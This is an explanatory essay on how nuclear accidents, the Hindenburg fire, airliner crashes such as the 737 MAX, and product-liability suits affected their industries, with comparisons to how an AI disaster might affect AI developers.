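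Csereklyei avoids this by examining how much nuclear capacity each of 31 countries began building each year from 1965 to 2009, controlling for the country's energy use and how much capacity it had started the year before. Three Mile Island had a strong negative effect in the United States but none worldwide. The estimate for Chernobyl implies that countries started about 56 percent less capacity than they otherwise would have, or 42 percent less if construction was already on a downward trend. The paper reports the first figure as 82 percent because it misreads a logarithm.

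Even the corrected figures are rough. In at least half of the country-years nobody started a reactor, and because zero has no logarithm, Csereklyei added one megawatt to every entry, which makes percentages hard to interpret. For each country, Csereklyei also tested more than 30,000 combinations of durations for the accidents' effects and kept the best fit, a method that tends to find effects whether or not they are real. One result was that a small Swiss accident in 1969 held back Chinese reactors until 2004. Csereklyei admits that this and several other results are "highly questionable".

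*Splitting Atoms* (Fuhrmann, 2012) examined 129 countries between 1965 and 2000 and found that major accidents made reactor construction substantially less likely, especially in democracies and in countries that had never invested in nuclear energy. This supports the earlier finding on Chernobyl, but the study also found an effect for Three Mile Island, so the evidence on that accident is divided.

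The harm to construction also lasted longer in some countries than in others. Csereklyei estimates that it had ended in China by 1995, in India by 1999 and in South Korea by 2005, and that Japan had none. It lasted at least until 2009 in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Africa. It lasted that long in France too, but France already got about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors in the mid-1980s and had little room for more. Distance from Chernobyl did not explain these differences. Political decisions after the first two accidents varied just as much, and several did not last, according to Csereklyei and, for Ukraine, The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown*.

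| Country | Decision | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | After a referendum prompted by Three Mile Island, to phase out nuclear power by 2010 | About two-thirds of the plants were still running at the end of 2010 |
| Italy | A referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl | All four plants closed |
| Finland | To halt new construction after Chernobyl | Work on a new reactor began in 2005 |
| Ukraine | A five-year moratorium on new plants, from 1990 | The government was promoting nuclear power again by 2016 |

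Italy is the only case of abandonment among them. Ukraine, which had suffered the disaster and had plenty of reason to leave, did not.

The industry's rivals may partly explain these differences. Makarin and colleagues traced campaign donations to members of the US Congress from 1979 to 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, they were more likely to vote against it, mainly on bills that passed or failed narrowly. Fossil-fuel firms also raised their donations by about 40 percent relative to other firms in the 1986 election cycle, though that estimate is imprecise. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to give many more speeches against nuclear energy. Members sponsored by other unions did not, and the miner-sponsored members showed no new interest in clean air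 or hospitals. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that public fear has more effect when an organised competitor can make use of it.

### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the grid. About an hour later a 14-metre wave washed away the diesel generators that were powering the cooling system. The plant's defences were built for a wave of 5.7 metres. Three reactors melted down at least in part, and hydrogen explosions released radioactive material, though less than a third of the amount released at Chernobyl. Around 85,000 people had to leave their homes.

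All of Japan's reactors went out of service in the following years, and the government dropped its plans for new ones. This was a moratorium, since the plants and their owners remained and the state developed new safety rules that might allow the plants to reopen.

Germany abandoned nuclear power after Fukushima, though it had suffered no accident itself. It disconnected about 8 of its 20 gigawatts of nuclear capacity almost at once, scheduled the rest to close by 2022, and shut the last three reactors in April 2023. But the country had first decided to leave nuclear power in 2000, and had reversed that decision only shortly before Fukushima. After the accident, the government returned to a policy that many people already supported. Csereklyei also thinks it debatable how much the government was acting on strategy and how much it was responding to the upcoming elections.

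Csereklyei saw little immediate change in policy in the United States or China. China had adopted plans to expand to seven or eight times its 2010 nuclear capacity, and state-owned corporations with firm government backing were building the reactors. Makarin and colleagues list 51 reactors under construction around 2019, of which only three were in western and central Europe and two in the United States. They estimate that recent Chinese reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. The cost of the two American reactors, in Georgia, had by then risen from an estimated $14 billion to $23 billion. Fear of radiation alone is unlikely to explain that difference, although regulation that tightened after accidents, and sometimes changed during construction, contributed to it.

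### What withdrawal cost

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) estimated the social cost of the phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. It used hourly records of power-plant operations and a machine-learning model to estimate how the shutdowns changed other plants' output, and found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. Most of the social cost comes from early deaths caused by the extra air pollution. Wholesale prices also rose, which, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, increased most electricity producers' profits at consumers' expense.

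The cost estimate depends heavily on the dollar value the researchers assigned to a life. An earlier version of the study, which Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) quotes, put the total at $12 billion a year and attributed over 70 percent of it to 1,100 additional deaths. That is more than $7.6 million per death, and a lower value would reduce the total. The estimate also assumes that Germany would otherwise have been the same had it kept its reactors. If the exit led the country to build wind and solar power faster, the true cost was lower, at least in later years.

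The exit also had a benefit, since it left fewer reactors that could melt down. Jarvis and colleagues conclude that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the exit worthwhile. Many Germans would answer that experts had underestimated the risk before, and that the waste remains dangerous for a very long time. Still, 1,100 deaths a year is a high toll for reducing a danger that kills nobody in most years.

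In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many additional deaths higher electricity prices caused in Japan after fossil fuels replaced its idle reactors. Households used less electricity as prices rose, and some evidently saved on heating, because deaths in very cold weather increased. The researchers treated the price rise as an external shock because households had not caused it.

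The researchers concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the accident. The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of the same research, puts the accident's toll at an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. Deaths from the higher prices exceed that total within four years only if the study's estimates hold for the whole of Japan. The abstract of the later journal version omits the comparison.

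The deaths from higher electricity prices are better compared with the deaths another accident might have caused than with those at Fukushima, which closing the other reactors could not undo. The study doesn't estimate how likely another accident was. The government could also have kept the reactors off and paid poor households' heating bills. The finding that people died in the cold because electricity cost more is better supported than the conclusion that Japan should have kept its reactors running.

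Places that stopped building reactors without shutting any down came to rely on older plants. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average age of reactors in democracies rose by nearly four years relative to other countries, because operators kept old plants running past their planned retirement. Old plants have more accidents, and newer designs are far less likely to suffer core damage, so public fear of reactors left people relying on some of the more dangerous ones. The researchers also estimate that the missing reactors led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide through air pollution, but that figure rests on the doubtful count of 389 missing reactors, and they warn readers not to take it literally.

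### A partial return

Japan restarted its first reactor under the new rules in 2015. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which owns the wrecked Fukushima plant, restarted a reactor for the first time since the accident. Verma and Williams counted more than 400 reactors in operation worldwide in 2025 and over 60 under construction. More than 30 countries have promised to triple nuclear capacity by 2050. However, much of the new construction is in Asia, and the countries that built most of the early reactors are now mostly maintaining them.

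AI has contributed a good deal to the American revival of nuclear power. National Review's *The Real Three Mile Island Disaster Was Shutting It Down* (2024) reported that Microsoft made a deal with Constellation Energy in September 2024 to restart Unit 1 at Three Mile Island. Cheap gas and flat electricity demand had driven American reactors out of business in the years around the unit's closure in 2019, but data centres have since increased demand. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype*, technology companies now sign long fixed-price contracts for nuclear power, and some buy stakes in firms developing small reactors.

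Accidents are no longer the main obstacle to new reactors. Weibezahn, Steigerwald and Aghahosseini (2026) say the debate has moved to whether banks will lend and who pays if a project overruns, and that governments are increasingly shifting that risk to taxpayers and electricity customers. Local opposition could still return. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities may reject nearby plants if they bear the risks but see few of the economic benefits.

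### How far the comparison with AI holds

In March 2025, Just Security published *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, an essay from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It warns that a public backlash could do to AI what "successive, preventable accidents" did to nuclear energy. The warning is about a single large AI disaster, but the evidence is three accidents over 32 years, in an industry whose largest market was shrinking before the first accident.

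The essay also cites a shaky figure, a 72 percent fall in reactor construction worldwide after Three Mile Island. Its source is an unnamed statistical analysis, and Csereklyei found no worldwide effect. The essay's claim that countries were over 90 percent less likely to build reactors after Chernobyl is at least correct about the direction of the effect.

Some of the comparison applies to AI. Public fear can be out of proportion to the physical harm, as it was after Three Mile Island. AI would start from a weaker position than nuclear power did, because most Americans are already more concerned than excited about it. Fear can also spread to other countries and to technology unlike the kind that failed. Italians voted against four reactors that had little in common with Chernobyl's. An AI company whose model resembled the one that failed could expect a harsher reaction.

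The nuclear record also suggests that such a reaction would be uneven. Construction suffered most in democracies and least where a determined state was paying for it. A disaster that stopped AI projects in the United States and Europe might therefore leave China's going, the outcome the essay warns of. AI also has rivals who might campaign against it, as coal and oil interests did against nuclear power. However, the professions AI threatens are more scattered than the coal industry was, and many of their members use AI themselves.

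AI software has no real equivalent to the long construction time of a reactor. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 had to get through two oil shocks, record interest rates and rewritten safety rules before it could sell any of the reactor's electricity. AI developers can train a model in months, send a corrected version to every customer in days, and withdraw a faulty one without writing off a decade of construction. So a halt to new AI models need not last a generation, and an ageing model is easier to repair than an ageing reactor if its maker is still in business and still controls the copies.

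Data centres, however, carry some of the same financial risks as reactors. They need large sums in advance, they depend on demand forecasts that may prove wrong, and their owners must pay interest whether or not the customers arrive. In the 1970s, American utilities ordered reactors expecting electricity demand to grow 7 percent a year, but it grew only 3 percent. If an accident struck the AI industry after a similar shortfall, it could contribute to the cancellation of half-built data centres, roughly as Three Mile Island did for half-built reactors. It would then be hard to tell whether the accident or the weak demand was responsible.

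Nuclear power is also unusually easy to replace. A kilowatt-hour from coal runs a refrigerator as well as one from uranium, so when Germany closed its reactors, customers didn't have to change how they lived or worked. They paid more, and some breathed worse air. In the earlier rule's terms, *S* was very close to *V*, so a modest increase in the perceived danger was enough to change the decision. Only a few dozen utilities and governments had to make that decision. AI does many different jobs for a very large number of buyers, and giving it up means finding people to do the work, going back to older software or leaving the work undone. Some of those jobs have a substitute nearly as good as coal was for uranium, while others have hardly any.

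## Why did airships disappear after a crash when airliners did not?

In early 1937, paying passengers could fly across the North Atlantic only by German airship. Two years after the *Hindenburg* burned, aeroplanes were making the trip in about half the time, and no airline has run a regular ocean service by airship since. Airliners have crashed many times, often killing far more people than the *Hindenburg* fire did, but air travel has kept growing.

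### The Hindenburg

The *Hindenburg* was a rigid airship, with a fabric-covered metal frame that held cells of hydrogen to lift it. On 6 May 1937 it caught fire while docking at Lakehurst, New Jersey, and its bow hit the ground just over half a minute later. The fire killed 13 of the 36 passengers, 22 of the 61 crew and one worker on the ground. Newsreel crews filmed it, and radio stations broadcast a reporter's horrified commentary the next day.

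By then other countries had given up on large airships. Britain's R101 hit a hillside in northern France in October 1930, on its first voyage to India, and burned. The crash killed 48 of the 54 people on board, including the minister in charge of the airship programme. The British government then scrapped the R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer, and built no more. The US Navy's *Akron* crashed at sea in 1933, killing 73 of the 76 people on board, twice the *Hindenburg*'s toll, even though it used helium, which doesn't burn. The Navy lost the *Macon* two years later and also stopped building rigid airships. The fire at Lakehurst therefore stopped the last remaining operator of large airships.

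People still wanted to travel by airship before the *Hindenburg* fire. The ship was half empty on its last flight, but its return flight was sold out. The company's older ship, the *Graf Zeppelin*, had flown more than a million miles without injuring a passenger. Nobody knows whether passengers would have come back after the fire, because the company never offered them another flight. It retired the *Graf Zeppelin* about six weeks after the fire, and its chairman, Hugo Eckener, vowed never again to use hydrogen in a passenger airship.

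That left helium, on which the United States had a monopoly. Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025) explains that the *Hindenburg* was flying on hydrogen because an American law of 1927 had effectively banned helium exports to save the gas for military use. The fire at first made the American government more willing to sell. President Franklin Roosevelt endorsed a recommendation to allow exports for commercial airships flying between the United States and other countries, and Congress changed the law later in 1937.

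The two governments then arranged a sale of 18 million cubic feet of helium, enough to fill a ship of the *Hindenburg*'s size about two and a half times. After Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, however, Harold Ickes, the US Secretary of the Interior, held up the sale because he thought the helium had military value, the New Zealand Herald's *GERMAN ZEPPELIN* (1938) reported in April. The Press Association's *HELIUM GAS* reported in May that the five other members of the board controlling such exports disagreed with him. But the law required a unanimous vote, and Roosevelt felt powerless to overrule Ickes. Eckener said he didn't see how the Zeppelin service could continue.

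After the *Hindenburg* crashed, Germany still flew a nearly identical airship, the second *Graf Zeppelin*, filled with hydrogen. It made 30 flights between September 1938 and August 1939, many for Nazi propaganda and a few to spy on British radar. The German air ministry let it fly only without passengers. In 1940 the government scrapped it and used the metal for warplanes.

Helium would have removed the danger of fire but made the ship harder to pay for. It lifts less than hydrogen, so the designers had cut the passenger places from 72 to 40. If the running costs stayed the same, fares would have had to rise by 80 percent. The *Hindenburg* had already been expensive to run, with about 40 regular crew members for 72 passengers.

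Airships were also facing faster competition. In June 1939 Pan American began carrying passengers from New York to Marseilles in flying boats that could hold up to 74 people. The journey took about 29 hours, compared with two to three days by airship, and a ticket cost $375. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* cites both the fire and the airships' slow speed in explaining why they failed. The war that began that September would have stopped German passenger flights in any case.

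So the fire ended passenger service at once, but it probably brought the end forward by only two or three years. A few safe seasons with helium might have attracted American investors and given the industry time to grow, but the airships would still have flown at 80 miles an hour just as aeroplanes became able to cross oceans.

Interest in airships also survived in some places, contrary to what Wooldridge suggested. During the Second World War the US Navy flew more than a hundred blimps, helium airships without a rigid frame, on anti-submarine patrols. Blimps suited that job because they could fly slowly and stay in the air all day, and aeroplanes were a poorer substitute on patrol than on passenger routes.

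### Jets that crashed and came back

Each of the four aircraft models below killed more people than the *Hindenburg*. Airlines or regulators grounded all of them, and all later carried passengers again, though the Comet did so only after a redesign.

| Aircraft | Accidents that led to the grounding | Time grounded | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet | Two in 1954, 56 deaths | Four and a half years | The new version sold poorly against Boeing's 707 |
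| McDonnell Douglas DC-10 | One in 1979, 273 deaths | Five weeks in the United States | Airlines flew passengers in it until 2014 |
| Concorde | One in 2000, 113 deaths | Fifteen months | Both its airlines retired it in 2003 |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Two in 2018 and 2019, 346 deaths | Twenty months in the United States | Boeing was still building and selling it in 2026 |

The Comet, the world's first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for British Overseas Airways, the state airline, in 1952. In January 1954 one broke up in the air near the island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets. Engineers hadn't found the cause, so they made dozens of changes to address possible ones. Flights resumed in March. Just over two weeks later another Comet broke up, near Naples.

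This time investigators put a whole aircraft in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin to imitate repeated flights. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open. The repeated pressure had made cracks grow from the corners of openings in the metal skin, where the stress was much higher than the designers had calculated.

De Havilland's redesigned Comet crossed the Atlantic with passengers in October 1958, three weeks before the larger and faster Boeing 707. De Havilland built little more than a hundred Comets of every version, while Boeing sold more than 800 civilian 707s. The accidents set De Havilland back by years, which gave its rivals time to study the findings and build a better aircraft. The Comet was small and had a short range, so it might have lost to the 707 anyway. Nobody concluded that jets as a class were unsafe. If a leading AI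 company had a similar accident, its competitors could likewise learn from it and take the company's customers.

Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, failed for different reasons. In July 2000, an Air France Concorde ran over a strip of metal while taking off from Paris. A tyre burst, and a piece of it struck the wing. Fuel poured from a ruptured tank and caught fire. Engineers lined the tanks with a tough synthetic fibre and fitted stronger tyres, and Concorde returned to service in November 2001.

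Concorde's whole fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights in 24 years, so a single fatal crash raised its fatal crash rate from zero to more than ten per million flights, far worse than that of ordinary jets.

Concorde's economics had been weak from the start. Only British Airways and Air France had ever flown it commercially in their own right, with 14 aircraft between them, and nobody was building a successor. Most passengers had always chosen subsonic airliners, which were comfortable and much cheaper, though they took about twice as long. The crash added to these problems by costing the airlines more than a year of ticket sales and the price of the modifications. Concorde returned to service two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when fewer people were crossing the Atlantic. In April 2003 the airlines announced its retirement, citing low passenger numbers and rising maintenance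 costs.

### How long passengers stayed away

The DC-10 offers the best evidence on how passengers react to crashes, because researchers studied its bookings after two of them. In May 1979 an engine tore off an American Airlines DC-10 as it left Chicago, after mechanics had damaged the engine's mounting during maintenance. The crash was the deadliest aviation accident in American history at the time, and the government grounded every DC-10 in the country that June.

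Barnett and LoFaso's *After the Crash* (1983) used the Civil Aeronautics Board's figures on each airline's market share to test whether fear had driven passengers to other types of aircraft. Comparing traffic before and after the crash would not have been enough, because an airline that offered fewer DC-10 flights would lose passengers even if nobody was afraid. After correcting for such effects, the study found no sign that travellers were still avoiding the aircraft within a year of the crash. However, market shares are a coarse measure and showed little about the first few weeks.

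In a second crash, in July 1989, an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and cut the lines that powered the flight controls. The crew steered with the remaining engines and crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, where more than 110 of the 296 people on board died. *The Market Response to the Sioux City DC‐10 Crash* (Barnett, Menighetti and Prete, 1992) examined reservations from travel agencies in five states. In the first few weeks after the crash, more than a third of the travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flew on other aircraft. Within two months, DC-10 bookings were within 10 percent of the level expected without the crash.

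The airlines apparently didn't win passengers back with cheaper DC-10 tickets, so the recovery seems to have been a real change in which aircraft people were willing to fly. American investigators published their report on the crash in November 1990, more than a year after most passengers had returned, which counts against the idea that customers stay away until somebody finds the cause. By September 1989 newspapers had turned to other stories, and many travellers had probably stopped checking which aircraft they were booking.

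Avoiding the DC-10 was also very easy, because a nervous traveller could often reach the same city on the same day in a Boeing. The earlier rule for choosing between a technology and its substitute would predict a large shift to other aircraft, which happened for a few weeks. The shift faded because people came to see less extra danger in flying the DC-10. The aircraft had been in service for 18 years by then, so one more crash changed its record very little.

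Other evidence on demand supports this. *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) compared airlines' traffic after a crash with the traffic they could have expected. It found little or no loss before 1978, when the US government stopped setting fares and routes, and only weak evidence of a loss afterwards. The later losses were roughly 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic. In Taiwan, airlines that had crashes between 1981 and 1999 lost more, on average about 22 percent of their traffic for two and a half months, or over half a month's traffic in total. Demand for their rivals also fell by about 5 percent for a while.

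### When rival airlines lost and when they gained

The more customers investors expect an airline to lose after an accident, the further its share price falls. Borenstein and Zimmerman used an event study, which measures how far a company's shares move relative to the market around the date of an event. They found that a crash lowered the value of the airline involved, but by very little compared with the accident's total cost to society. Insurance covers most of an airline's direct costs, and the loss of customers, which it can't insure against, was small. Fear of losing passengers was therefore a weak reason for an airline to spend more on safety.

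How much a crash hurts an airline depends partly on whether the airline was to blame. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, found that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault and hardly changed after those that were not. Part of the fall reflected the higher insurance premiums that an airline at fault could expect to pay, and the rest reflected damage to its reputation.

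Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that the more people a crash killed, the further the airline's shares fell. Rivals' shares rose after accidents with few deaths and fell after large disasters. Investors evidently expected a small accident to send passengers to other airlines and a large one to put some of them off flying.

Both effects can also follow the same crash. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, studied the airlines that had not crashed and measured how much each competed with the one that had. Their method amounts to fitting a line:

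*r* = *a* + *b* × *m*

Here *r* is the movement in a rival's shares beyond what the market would explain, and *m* is how far its business overlaps with that of the crashed airline. The constant *a* is the harm to every airline, and *b* is the gain from passengers who switch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is −1 percent and *b* is 3 percent. A rival with no overlap would lose 1 percent, one with an overlap of a third would break even, and one that competed everywhere would gain 2 percent. Bosch and colleagues found evidence of both effects. The crashed airline lost 2.7 percent over the first three days, according to a student thesis by Havelaar that summarises the study.

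The closest competitors do best even though people might be expected to suspect them first, because two airlines that serve the same cities needn't share pilots, mechanics or aircraft. The result is different when companies do share something suspect. *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing* (Cró, Moutinho and Martins, 2025) examined eight nonfatal incidents involving Boeing aircraft in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, while those of its rivals Airbus and Embraer rose. Airlines as a group showed no clear effect, but those with mostly Boeing fleets lost value, as did low-cost carriers and airlines with poor safety records.

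AI developers compete for the same customers but build their models in similar ways, so an accident at one could both help and harm the others. The airline results suggest that the harm would be more likely to outweigh the help after a disaster with many deaths. Firms that build their products on a single developer's model would be in the position of an airline that owns only Boeings.

All these studies measure changes over days, and a share price can fall a few percent without any customer leaving. For AI, they are mainly useful for predicting the direction of the effect. Its size would depend on how much more doubtful the public was about AI than about flying.

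### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX is the closest parallel to an AI accident, because faulty automation was central to both of the aircraft's crashes and every 737 MAX had it. Boeing had given an old design larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the nose was too high. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

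On 29 October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave a false reading. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots how to switch the system off and left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix. The FAA estimated internally that, without one, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 the same failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

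China grounded the MAX the next day. Other countries followed, including the United States on 13 March. The first crash could be blamed on the airline or the crew, but a second on another continent, with a similar flight path, made a shared fault the obvious explanation. Doubts about Boeing's honesty also grew, and in January 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had misled regulators about MCAS.

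Boeing kept building the 737 MAX for most of 2019 and parked the finished aircraft, then stopped production for several months in 2020. Customers cancelled more than 600 MAX orders that year, and safety was only one of their reasons. Many contracts let a buyer cancel without penalty once a delivery was a year late, and the Covid-19 pandemic had left airlines with far more aircraft than they could fill. As with the American reactors that utilities cancelled after Three Mile Island, the effects of the crashes are hard to separate from those of the slump in demand.

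The fix was fairly simple. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time they show a problem, and can't overpower the pilot. Pilots also have to train in a simulator for a failure. The FAA cleared the aircraft in November 2020, and European regulators cleared it in January 2021 after their own review. Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers in it again until January 2023.

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing MAX in flight, although nobody died. Cró and colleagues report that an FAA audit of MAX production then found failures in 33 of 89 tests. Ryanair, whose fleet is all Boeing, faced delays to 30 percent of the aircraft it had on order and planned fewer flights as a result.

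Even so, airlines have kept buying. Catchpole (2026), in *Boeing jet deliveries drop 14% in October*, reports that Boeing took 165 orders that month with no cancellations, its best October since 1997. A single leasing company, Avolon, ordered 140 of those jets, all of them MAXs. Boeing had booked 300 orders in the previous three months, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026*.

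Boeing has had more trouble making the MAX than selling it. It delivered 32 MAX jets in October 2026, down from 43 in September, and its chief executive said it would miss its target of about 500 for the year. Catchpole attributes the difficulty partly to a shortage of wings. KIRO 7's *Boeing’s 737 MAX deliveries fall to lowest monthly total since November 2025* (2026) adds that the company was preparing to cut about 5 percent of its airliner staff and scale back planned production increases. From January through October, it delivered 524 jets of all types, while Airbus delivered 621. The crashes and later quality problems have considerably weakened Boeing's position, but the MAX is still on the market.

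### What let the MAX return

The two MAX crashes killed nearly ten times as many people as the *Hindenburg* fire, at a time when pictures spread much faster. Four circumstances helped the MAX survive commercially.

Investigators had found a cause that engineers could describe exactly. Flight recorders showed the false reading and each downward push of the nose, so Boeing's correction addressed a known sequence of events. Governments had set up aviation regulators decades earlier, and these could certify the correction. Airlines therefore didn't have to rely on Boeing's assurances at a time when the company's credibility was in doubt.

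The other two circumstances had little to do with safety. When the grounding began, airlines had more than 4,000 undelivered MAX jets on order and had planned routes, trained pilots and arranged finance around them. Their only large alternative was the Airbus A320 family, which already had a waiting list years long. An airline that left Boeing in 2019 would have joined the back of that queue and paid to retrain its crews. Passengers could avoid the MAX by buying a different ticket, but airlines decide which aircraft to buy, and switching was much more expensive for them.

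Commercial aviation also benefited because manufacturers could still sell airliners after crashes. American makers of small private aircraft, by contrast, cut back sharply because of the cost of lawsuits.

A single AI company would have less protection than Boeing, because a business that buys access to a model over the internet can often switch to a competitor in days or weeks, without waiting for a factory to build anything.

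Finding the cause of an AI catastrophe could also be harder. MCAS followed a short set of rules that engineers could read and test. A modern AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. Investigators might have a full record of what the model did without being able to show why it did it, or to prove that it wouldn't do it again. The developer could retrain the model, add safeguards and resume sales, but it would be taking the same risk that British Overseas Airways took in March 1954, when it put its modified Comets back into service without knowing why the first one had broken up.

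## Can insurers and lawsuits force a technology off the market?

A product can disappear while people still want to buy it. In the 1980s, American doctors still wanted the whooping cough vaccine and flying schools still wanted new training aircraft, but several manufacturers stopped selling them because they feared what future lawsuits might cost them.

A seller can usually recover a known cost by raising its price. Suppose a company earns $5 million a year from a component and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of facing lawsuits that cost $1 billion. The expected cost is $1 million a year, and customers might accept a price rise to cover it. But if the company's lawyers can say only that the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20, the expected cost could be anywhere from $1 million to $50 million a year, and the company can't tell what price would be high enough.

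An insurer has the same difficulty and also has to worry that the firms most eager for cover are the ones that know they are dangerous, so it may exclude the risk from its policies. Without cover, the company would be risking its other businesses for $5 million a year. A large firm that earns little from the component is likely to give it up early, even if its customers can't make their own products without it.

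### Vaccines that doctors still wanted

In April 1982 a Washington television station broadcast *DPT: Vaccine Roulette*, a documentary in which parents blamed the DTP vaccine for their children's brain damage. The vaccine protected children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Families filed nine suits against DTP manufacturers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales.

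Lederle then had production problems in 1984, and federal health officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses for toddlers and for children starting school. One of the other manufacturers returned in 1985, but the price kept rising. A dose cost well under a dollar in 1982. By 1986 it cost $11.40, including about $8 for liability.

Later research gave the lawsuits little support. Berkovic and colleagues (2006) tested 14 patients whose brain damage had begun soon after a vaccination and found that 11 had a genetic mutation associated with severe childhood epilepsy. Manufacturers had nearly stopped supplying a vaccine that probably hadn't caused most of the injuries blamed on it. In Britain, where a similar scare began in the 1970s, parents rather than manufacturers turned away from the vaccine. The share of children vaccinated against whooping cough fell from about 80 percent to about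 30 percent, and epidemics followed.

Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Families must apply to a federal programme before they can sue, and it pays for recognised injuries whether or not the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on each dose funds the payments. Manufacturers are still liable for badly made vaccines, but not for unavoidable side effects of properly made ones that carry adequate warnings. By the early 1990s the price of DTP had fallen somewhat, though it now included a tax of $4.56 a dose. The law kept the remaining manufacturers in business but attracted few new ones, partly because vaccines earned less than other drugs.

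Ten years earlier, in 1976, insurers nearly stopped a swine flu vaccine that the government wanted for the whole population by refusing to cover its manufacturers. Congress agreed that people would sue the government instead, and more than 40 million Americans were vaccinated within months. The programme ended early after some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder, and taxpayers paid the compensation.

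### Small aircraft

Makers of small private aircraft were liable for everything they had ever sold. A propeller aircraft can fly for decades, so by the 1980s a company that sold a few hundred a year could face lawsuits over tens of thousands of old ones. The industry's liability costs rose from about $24 million a year in the late 1970s to about $210 million in 1985. That was about $1,400 for each new aircraft sold in the late 1970s and more than $100,000 for each one sold in 1985. Higher prices reduced sales, so the liability costs of old aircraft had to be spread over fewer new ones.

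Cessna, the largest manufacturer, stopped making piston aircraft in 1986, and its competitor Piper went bankrupt in 1991. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 then barred most suits over a small aircraft or part more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to resume production if such a law passed, and it resumed in 1996.

| Year | New American piston aircraft | State of the industry |
|---|---|---|
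| 1978 | About 17,000 | The peak |
| 1986 | About 1,100 | Cessna stops production |
| 1994 | About 500 | Congress limits old claims |
| 2000 | About 1,900 | Cessna is back, and new firms such as Cirrus have entered |

Deliveries nearly quadrupled in the six years after the law but were still about a ninth of their peak, so liability was evidently only part of the problem. Most of the fall had happened by 1983, when fuel was expensive, interest rates were high and pilots could choose among thousands of good used aircraft. New aircraft also remained expensive. Cessna's basic four-seater cost about $124,500 in 1997, roughly double its 1986 price before adjusting for inflation.

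The law doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) compared aircraft before and after they passed the 18-year limit. Accidents became about 14 percent less likely once the manufacturer was no longer liable, apparently because owners and pilots who couldn't sue took more care.

### Suppliers with little to gain

In the 1980s a small Texas company called Vitek made jaw implants coated with a material containing Teflon. The implants broke apart in many patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them. Meanwhile, women with silicone breast implants brought thousands of suits against Dow Corning and its parent companies. In the early 1990s DuPont, Dow Chemical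 and Dow Corning told makers of permanent implants that they would stop or restrict supplies. These decisions also affected heart valves and artificial blood vessels, which nobody had shown to be defective.

In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo measured the effect on invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, before and after 1990. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices. The suppliers' own patenting in polymers didn't change significantly, presumably because implants were a small part of their business. So the suits did the most harm to innovation in companies further down the supply chain, many of which had never had a faulty product.

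In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which let suppliers of raw materials and parts get dismissed early from most implant lawsuits. They stayed liable if they had also made or sold the implant, or if the material didn't meet the agreed specification. The law didn't cover breast implants. Implant patenting recovered in the following years, but other things were also changing in medicine, so the law may not have been the only cause.

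Another study by Galasso and Luo, *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), found that an accident can increase innovation. In 2009 a Los Angeles hospital discovered that it had given about 200 patients up to eight times the intended radiation dose during CT brain scans, and reports of overdoses at other hospitals followed. The study used patents and federal product clearances to compare radiation scanners with other diagnostic devices. After the news, manufacturers developed more technology for reducing radiation and brought more new products to market.

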